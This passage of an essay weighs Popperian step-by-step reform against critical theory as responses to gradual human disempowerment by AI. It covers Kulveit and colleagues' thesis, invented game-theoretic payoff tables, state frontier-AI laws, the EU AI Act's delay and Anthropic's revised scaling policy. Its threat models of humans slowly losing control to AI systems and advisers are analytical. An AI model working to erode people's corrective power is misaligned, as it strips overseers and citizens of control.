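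The numbers are invented, but they fit the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which is about workers in general rather than decision-makers specifically. In that model, a firm keeps everything it saves but bears only part of the lost sales it causes, so competition makes the trap worse. With ten firms, each would bear only 0.4 of the 4 in lost sales that it causes. A firm that kept its managers while the others replaced theirs would earn 6.4, against 9 if it replaced them too. A monopolist would keep its managers, because it would lose 4 to save 3.

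There would be no trap if the managers found other work and went on spending 2 of the 4, because both firms would then earn 11 by replacing them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, but note that displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Firms would also replace fewer people if some tasks were harder to automate than others. Even so, with the values in the paper's illustration, firms in very competitive markets automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

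The table counts only profits, but Kulveit and colleagues are worried about influence. Suppose the replaced managers' spending made no difference to either firm, and the only loss was that citizens no longer had people inside the firms who might refuse a harmful order. Both firms would then earn 13 by replacing their managers. They would not even have a reason to want an agreement, because the loss would fall entirely on other people. A loss of influence may therefore be harder to prevent than the loss of profits in the table.

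### What the thesis shares with critical theory

Like the baker who switches to cheaper flour because a supermarket has opened nearby, these firms respond sensibly to pressure and pass it on to others. An inspector who examined them one at a time would find no faulty machine or wicked manager, because the harm comes from the normal working of the whole system. Adorno and the Frankfurt School looked for the source of social harm in the same place.

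But the two theories treat dependence differently. Adorno followed Hegel in seeing workers' dependence on wages as a harm. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that employers and governments have also depended on workers, and that this has protected people. The man who punches eyelets needs his wages, but he and his fellow workers can strike because the merchant needs their labour. Employers' need for healthy, trained workers was also one of Claus Offe's reasons for expecting the welfare state to last. If machines replaced those workers, governments might abolish the welfare state he expected them to keep repairing.

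The theories also disagree about the present. Adorno thought society as a whole was already bad, while Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people fairly well but could stop doing so. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that their thesis assumes institutions are still close enough to human interests to correct themselves, and that a public which already reasons badly may be unable to recognise the problem or coordinate a response. If so, people have less influence left to lose and are less able to defend it.

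In Habermas's terms, most of the thesis describes a system, because it links variables that researchers can measure. It claims, for example, that governments do less for citizens when they depend less on citizens' labour and taxes. Oil states provide a rough test. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is a secure democracy, so a government's need for taxpayers cannot be the whole explanation. Norway was already democratic when it found its oil, and perhaps established institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. Because such evidence can count against the claim, Albert could not have objected that it was immune to criticism.

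Two parts of the thesis are harder to test, and so closer to Adorno's totality. If AI-made entertainment changes what people want, a survey may find them satisfied only because their wants have changed. Adorno's claim that society forms people to the core posed the same difficulty for researchers. The prediction of an irreversible, worldwide loss is hard to test because there is only one world to observe, and conclusive evidence would arrive after people had lost the means to act on it. A reader can therefore accept many of the individual links and still doubt that together they lead to permanent disempowerment.

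### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are sceptical of both utopian and dystopian forecasts. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because firms and public bodies change more slowly than laboratories. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Productivity rose when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how people worked in them.

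Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness. They also cite a study from August 2024, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old, but their argument rests mainly on the history of earlier technologies.

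*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a published reply, objects that a technology can spread slowly and still differ in kind from everything before it. This is a good defense of Kulveit and colleagues, who never predicted a sudden change. Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but they may not use it if each year's loss is small.

The more important disagreement is over whether firms will still need people to make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They could object that the table for the game above leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose unsupervised AI made errors that cost a firm 2 a year. If its rival kept its managers, the firm would earn 10 by keeping its own and 9 by replacing them. If its rival replaced its managers, the firm would earn 8 by keeping its own and 7 by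 replacing them, so both firms would keep their managers.

This protection would last only as long as human supervision was worth paying for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to supervise it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive. A manager who keeps checking when he finds an error in every ten decisions will probably start approving everything when he finds one in every ten thousand, and the firm will then have less reason to keep paying him.

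### AI advisers

80,000 Hours lists the objection that advanced AI could itself help people solve the problem of disempowerment, if they avoid the other dangers. For example, an honest AI adviser could explain a new law to every citizen it would harm and help them write to parliament.

That would be valuable, but it would not change either firm's incentives. An honest adviser would still recommend replacing the managers, because the firm would earn more. Good advice also would not restore the bargaining power of people whose work nobody needs. Commenters on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disagreed about how far technical success would help. One thought that even if researchers fully solved the technical problems, nobody would know what to do next. Another disputed this by appealing to corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it. But those people would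 be the system's operators, whose interests may differ from everyone else's.

People can also lose control through an AI's advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses an AI system that only gives advice but can gain influence over a person by doing so. For example, a woman might follow a program's advice about her savings for five years because it has done well. By the sixth year she has stopped reading about investments and can no longer tell whether the advice is still good. She could ignore it at any time, but she would have to guess what to do instead.

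However, following advice need not be harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, distinguishes deference from what it calls situational disempowerment, which affects a person in a particular situation. Gradual disempowerment is more permanent and affects whole institutions. The study connects the two kinds of disempowerment by suggesting that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win business because they are efficient, but their work no longer reflects what people working without AI would have valued, economically important work could drift away from human values, even with a human on every team.

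### Resistance and adaptation

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out society's ability to fight back. He also examines a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many jobs now at risk belong to skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

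He thinks both scenarios neglect theorists of conflict, including Ralf Dahrendorf, who organised the Tübingen session. The criticism would also apply to Adorno, who saw no group that could change society.

Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. This fits the rest of their argument, because a government with automated police need not worry that officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. But they also assume that most people rebel only after the government has such forces. If people organise earlier, while employers and ministers still need them, the outcome could be different.

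The screenwriters' strike therefore supports both sides. It shows that workers can win rules on AI, but these workers won because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone. Other members of the public may also oppose resistance. Jedlička himself expects that people whose jobs depend on the AI industry might join its owners in defending it.

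He also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger worker protections, while China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use the technology. Such differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, though a country that holds back may face the same pressure as the cautious firm in the game. His criticism succeeds against anyone who thinks disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues say only that it could happen.

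Institutions also learn from accidents. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed. Regulators responded with new rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that governments can regulate new dangers as they arise. But the crash was obvious to everyone, and a slow loss of influence may never cause a single event that everyone agrees is a failure.

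### Would it be bad?

Some people accept that humans may lose power but do not think this must be a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit (2025), the forum post announcing the first version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that European aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people now regret this.

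The comparison shows that a group can lose its privileges without coming to harm. But an impoverished earl was still a member of society who could take a job and who, in time, had the same vote as everyone else. Humans who had lost both their economic value and their political influence would depend entirely on the goodwill of whichever people or AI systems made the decisions.

80,000 Hours accepts that benevolent AI systems might run a society in which people flourish, or that humanity might choose to leave the future to worthy successors. But it worries that people could hand over control without meaning to, and in a way that few of them would endorse. The organisation is also very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

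### What the current figures measure

The available figures show AI entering working life, but they are rough. The headline figure from August 2024 counts users, so a baker who asks a chatbot to write a menu counts the same as a banker who lets it decide on loans. The share of working hours is more informative, but it does not show who made the decisions in those hours. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that roughly 80 per cent of American workers hold jobs with tasks that language models could automate. That estimate concerns what AI might do, and a job with one such task is very different from a job made up entirely of them.

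Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to early signs, in 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that AI is affecting entry-level workers disproportionately. Researchers have to separate this effect from ordinary slumps, in which firms also tend to hire fewer beginners. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also mention that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026 and said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Company announcements like this are weaker evidence, because a chief executive may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI than to admit that the firm hired too many people.

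One of their examples comes closer to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The bank Goldman Sachs and the technology company Infosys use Devin, an AI program that writes software and reportedly lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. If that is right, each such team has four fewer people who could refuse a bad instruction. But the claim rests on press and company reports, and this kind of work suits AI unusually well.

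None of these figures directly measures a loss of human influence. Firms can use AI widely while people still decide what it is for. Employment does not measure political control either, because voters can firmly control the government while young people have trouble finding work, and officials could approve whatever the software recommends even if everyone had a job. Even the report about Devin does not show whether the remaining engineer still decides what the software should do, or whether the firm could go back to a team of five.

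The concept of AI-driven disempowerment needs more work before anyone can measure it well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale on which 0 means people have no meaningful agency and 1 means they have strong influence, but it leaves open how that influence is divided among them. A score of 0.8 could describe a democracy or a country run by a few hundred people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even if researchers consider only military systems. It also warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

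A more direct measure would have to be based on particular decisions. Suppose a city council uses AI to draft its budget and rejects two of every hundred proposals. The councillors may reject so few because the proposals are good, or because they no longer understand the budget well enough to object. An auditor could not tell which from the rejection rate, but she could ask the councillors to draw up one department's budget without the system and see whether they still can.

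## Whether step-by-step reform can meet AI-driven disempowerment

If the councillors find they cannot draw up a budget without the AI system, a follower of Popper would expect them to find out why and fix the problem. Such trial and error works only if people can notice an error, trace it to a cause and undo the step that led to it, and if their critics have enough power to make somebody act. A slow transfer of decisions to AI makes all of these conditions harder to meet, especially the last, because people would be losing the power to correct mistakes.

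### Harm that nobody reports

Popper relied on complaints from people who suffer. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage they call relative disempowerment, in which most people have little to complain about. The economy grows, crime falls and public services improve, while citizens have less and less effect on what companies and governments do.

Recent AI laws rely on a different signal, the serious accident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is meant to prevent catastrophes. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, it defines a catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, such as killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or doing over a billion dollars of damage to property. If 400 towns handed their budgets to the same program over ten years and their councillors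 gradually forgot how budgets work, nobody would be hurt and no property would be damaged, so this would not count as a catastrophe under the Act.

Governments could look for such losses instead of waiting for complaints. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. For politics, they suggest measuring how complex legislation has become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

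These figures would be useful but hard to interpret. If AI makes 30 per cent of a bank's major decisions, its managers may have lost control or may have delegated the routine ones. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and when the loss of influence becomes critical. A government that wants to learn from the figures would have to decide beforehand what result would worry it, because otherwise it could call each new level normal.

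### Effects that are hard to trace

Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time. But thousands of offices and firms are adopting AI at once, and none of them needs the others' permission.

Researchers could still trace some of the effects. A state could give a new program to half of its benefit offices, chosen by lot. Three years later, it could give staff in both halves the same difficult cases to decide without software. If those who had used the program did much worse, the program would probably be the cause. As with the French job seekers, such a trial can't isolate the effect of something both halves share, like a government that depends on taxes from AI companies.

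The program may also change before the trial ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had this problem with a much narrower question. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the tests did not show high risk either. It supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A change of program would matter less in the benefit office trial, because people may lose a skill they no longer practise whichever program replaces it.

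### Steps that become harder to undo

A firm can cancel an AI subscription in an afternoon, but it may no longer have anyone who can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary, so the number of skilled people can start to fall before anyone automates the job.

Suppose the tax office that replaced 5,000 clerks with software and 50 supervisors wants to rehire them. Some have retired, and others have forgotten the rules. If the colleges can train 400 new clerks a year, the office will need more than twelve years to replace them all. Automation was easy to reverse in the first year, but without any further decision it had become nearly permanent by the tenth.

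The office could have protected itself by keeping 500 clerks to handle a random sample of tax returns without the software. This would cost money every year, but it would preserve the clerks' skills and let the office check whether the software's results were fair. A public office can do this because it has no competitors. A private firm that kept spare staff would have higher costs than its rivals, so it would probably keep them only if the law required every firm to.

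### A race between decline and correction

Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may undermine the usual ways societies correct their course. The illustration below shows why timing would then matter. Its rates of decline are invented, and nobody has measured a real one.

Suppose the public's power to correct its institutions starts at 100 and falls by a fixed percentage each year, and an effective law comes seven years after the first signs of trouble.

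| Yearly fall in corrective power | Time until it halves | Power left when the law takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.6 years | 48 |
| 5 per cent | 13.5 years | 70 |

If the public needs at least half its original power to enforce the law against powerful opponents, the law arrives about five months too late in the first case and more than six years early in the second.

The table is optimistic in assuming that the law always takes seven years. People who are losing influence will probably take longer to pass it. Suppose the law needs seven years of work at full strength, and progress each year is proportional to the power people still have. The law then takes about 8.7 years if power falls by 5 per cent a year, and 12.7 years if it falls by 10 per cent. At the faster rate, all the effort people could ever make adds up to about nine and a half years at full strength, so a reform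 that needed ten would never be finished.

Seven years is a reasonable estimate of the time a complicated law takes to go from proposal to application. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. American states have been quicker. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect about a year and a half later.

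Small steps could still help in this illustration. A modest measure that cut the yearly fall from 10 to 5 per cent would add almost seven years to the time before power halves, about as long as the larger reform needs. But the measure would have to come early, and people would have to use the extra time.

### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for step-by-step reform in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. Hospitals, employers, courts and schools all decide how to use it, so people can influence the result in many places without designing one rule in advance for everything AI might do.

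Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens. It means preparing a society to limit harm and keep its important functions when something goes wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies that should help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, employing more technical experts in government, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers. They also want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how much people will learn from it.

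This suits the problem because a free press and secure workers help people correct governments and companies, so these policies would slow the decline in the illustration. Popper would have put them first for the same reason. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised resilience to potentially catastrophic risks, but they later said they should have been clearer that it also matters for more diffuse risks.

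Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures can make matters worse. If a government licenses only a few companies to build powerful AI, it may find them easier to monitor, but it also gives them more power over everyone else. A policy meant to prevent an AI takeover could therefore speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to encourage competition and have several regulators, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected.

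Their argument depends on organisations having a choice about how to use AI. A hospital has less choice if it would lose patients or funding by working more slowly than its neighbours. Being able to make decisions at many points does not give people much control if the same pressure acts at every point.

### Three state laws that build on one another

American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers in a way that Popper would recognise. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York adopted a similar law but shortened the reporting period to 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's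 *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports towards independent verification.

New York also revised its law before it took effect. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the definitions closer to California's, limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, reduced the penalties and created an oversight office.

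The law leaves room for further corrections. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, and the oversight office will publish annual reports. Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors, said in the governor's announcement (EIN Presswire, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*) that it prepared the way for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action". In November 2026, New York opened its registration portal for developers and launched a research centre at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help the oversight office review companies' frameworks.

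No one will know for some time how well these measures work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028. Comparing the states will also be hard, because the same few companies operate in all of them. If an auditor in Illinois makes a company more careful, people in California will benefit too, and California's law may appear to work better than it does. A more useful test would be whether auditors find serious faults that the companies had not reported.

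Illinois's new AI law prevents local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This spares companies from following dozens of different rules, but cities can no longer try out rules that the rest of the state might learn from and copy.

These laws have a more basic limit as a remedy for disempowerment. They apply to companies that train the most powerful models, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a business does not take on the developers' duties by buying an ordinary AI application. The developer of the tax office's software could publish an excellent framework, report every incident on time and pass every audit, and the office could still replace nearly all its clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people have the most influence where organisations use AI, and these laws mostly do not cover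 that use.

### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act covers some of those uses. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that help employers choose between job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

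The delay can be read as learning. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the standards were not ready. If the Union had enforced the duties anyway, companies would have had to guess what inspectors wanted, and inspectors could have learned little from the results.

The postponement can also be read as a concession to companies that wanted fewer rules. Both accounts may be partly true, and the new date alone is not enough to tell which matters more. The explanation about learning will look more plausible if the standards are ready in 2027 and the duties then apply, and less plausible if the Union postpones the duties again for the same reason. In the illustration, the public would lose about 7 per cent of its remaining power during a sixteen-month delay at the slower rate of decline, and 13 per cent at the faster one. Legislators should therefore take this loss into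 account even when they have a good reason to wait.

### A pledge that depended on competitors

A critic in Adorno's tradition would expect any firm that restrains itself to come under pressure from firms that don't. Anthropic's safety policy is a good test of this, because the company made an unusually demanding promise and later explained why it had withdrawn that promise.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this general commitment.

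Anthropic's main reason was what its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls a "collective action problem". The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the forefront. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *Time* that the company did not feel that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

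Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety. Future models might also need some safeguards that no single company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

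Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. It makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and arguably when the public most needs some developer to be careful.

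This supports the structural case, but it is only one example. Anthropic changed the policy before competition had forced it to choose, and it has a commercial interest in the explanation it gave. The original promise may also have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

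The policy also had some success as a small step. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to GovAI, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a basis for the laws in California and New York. Restraint spread when it required fairly little sacrifice, but did not hold when it might have meant stopping while others continued.

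Anthropic's review followed Popper's advice fairly closely. The company listed what it had expected the policy to achieve, compared this with what happened and published the differences. It concluded that some of the problem lay outside any single company's control. Trial and error can therefore reveal a structural cause even when the people running the trial cannot remove it. Popper would have been less happy that Anthropic chose the standards, judged its own results and changed the promise, while the people who would suffer if it was wrong had no vote.

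### Slowing down together

AI companies that cannot risk stopping alone might be able to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised his company would do the same.

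Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies is a small step that could make a larger one possible. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has to know what they are doing, and it has little reason to trust their public statements. Such promises become easier to keep if trusted outsiders can see inside each company. In André Gorz's terms, the measure would be valuable mainly because it allowed this agreement, and less because of the faults the evaluators found.

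An agreement to slow down would face other obstacles. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back, so governments would have to make an exception. A pact between the leading companies could also strengthen their hold on the market, and any company or country that stayed out would gain from the others' restraint.

Even a successful agreement would mainly give people more time. Evaluators who check whether a model could help build a weapon will not find out whether councillors still understand their budget. If AI developed at half the speed, people might lose influence more slowly, but they would still need a way to stop losing it.

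### Remedies that change what firms and governments gain

Besides measuring the problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of property and taxing revenue from AI. They also want to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep AI-written laws and decisions understandable, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because when a government forbids a valuable use of AI, it gives people a reason to evade the rule. For example, a firm required to keep a human manager might pay one person to approve whatever the software recommends.

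A tax works differently because it changes what a firm gains. In the two-firm game, a firm that replaced its managers gained 1, after its own lost sales, but cost its rival 2. If the government charges 2 for each replacement, a firm that replaces its managers earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps its own, and 7 instead of 8 if its rival replaces them. Both firms therefore keep their managers and earn 10, so a single tax, which parliament can adjust every year, removes the trap.

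The tax is harder to set if replacing managers reduces citizens' influence instead of the other firm's sales. In that version of the game, both firms gain 3 by replacing their managers, so the tax has to be more than 3, and both have a reason to campaign against it. Nobody knows how much money the influence is worth. Parliament could start with a low tax and raise it if firms kept replacing people in important decisions, but a firm might move those decisions to a country without the tax.

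How a government uses the revenue also matters. Paying it out to people who have lost their wages would ease the economic problem, because they could keep buying what they need. But it would make the political problem worse because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its taxes.

People might be more independent if they owned part of the AI companies through a public or employee fund like Rudolf Meidner's. But a fund that acquired 2 per cent of a company's value a year would need about 35 years to own half. In the illustration, the public would by then have only 17 per cent of its corrective power left at the slower rate of decline, and less than 3 per cent at the faster one. The fund would have to grow much faster, which would give the present owners more reason to fight it.

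Ownership might not be enough for people to keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own shares but do not understand or control what the companies do could lose influence in the same way.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine recommend developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, so that firms and governments continue to need them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a smaller measure for journalism. AI companies can impose poor terms on publishers, which cannot bargain as a group, so a regulator could require the two sides to negotiate. This would give publishers more power in every later negotiation without forbidding any use of AI.

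The remedies differ both in how much they would change at once and in whether they reach the incentives behind the problem.

| Remedy | Size of the step | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human and AI influence | Small | Shows the loss but leaves incentives alone |
| Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Small | The conduct of individual developers |
| Trained staff who work without AI | Small in each office | The ability to reverse a decision |
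| Required human oversight | Medium | Particular decisions, while the pressure to automate remains |
| Tax on replacing people | Small at first, and adjustable | What firms gain by automating |
| Bargaining rights for publishers | Small | The balance of power in one industry |
| Public or employee ownership of AI companies | Small each year, large in total | Who receives the profits and perhaps who controls the companies |
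| International agreement on pace | Large | Competition between companies and between states |

Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into ecosystem alignment, their term for keeping a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values. Ecosystem alignment does not fit in the table because nobody yet knows what it would require. They acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

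### Where each approach helps, and where neither does

Popper's method suits the uses of AI that a public body controls. A benefits agency can introduce an AI program in some offices first, test whether its staff keep their skills, and withdraw the program while it still has people who can do the work. The method also suits the dangers that the new state laws cover, because a serious accident is easy to notice and an auditor can compare a company's promises with its conduct. In both cases, reformers can begin without a theory of the whole society.

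The structural approach explains more where competition decides the outcome. A reformer who asks each firm to keep people in charge will keep being disappointed, and may blame the firms for what their incentives cause. But the tax on replacing managers is structural, because it starts with a claim about how firms affect one another, and also piecemeal, because parliament can change the rate if the claim proves wrong. Albert would have accepted that kind of theory, and Habermas's concern about which problems officials choose to work on is a good reason to look for one.

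The order of the reforms also matters more here than in most of Popper's examples. A government that first protects its critics, keeps trained staff and broadens its tax base will be better able to correct whatever it does next. If it instead hands its administration to software and plans to add safeguards later, the people who would have demanded those safeguards may have little power left.

Neither approach works well where states compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if some countries give up the economic gains from AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence. Popper's reformers need a government that can change the rules for everyone involved, and the world has none. A national parliament can correct its own laws, but it cannot repeal another country's decision to automate its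 army. Adorno's theory would lead us to expect this competitive pressure but offers no way to remove it. A treaty might help, though each government would have to give up an advantage before it could be sure that the others had done so.

Changes in what people want are also difficult for both sides. If a generation grows up preferring to let programs decide for it, few people will complain, and elections will show that most of them are content. Popper would have no sufferers to listen to. Adorno could compare the society's claim to govern itself with how it actually makes decisions, and he might find a large gap. But this criticism would affect people only if they cared about the claim, and by then they might regard self-government as an outdated chore.
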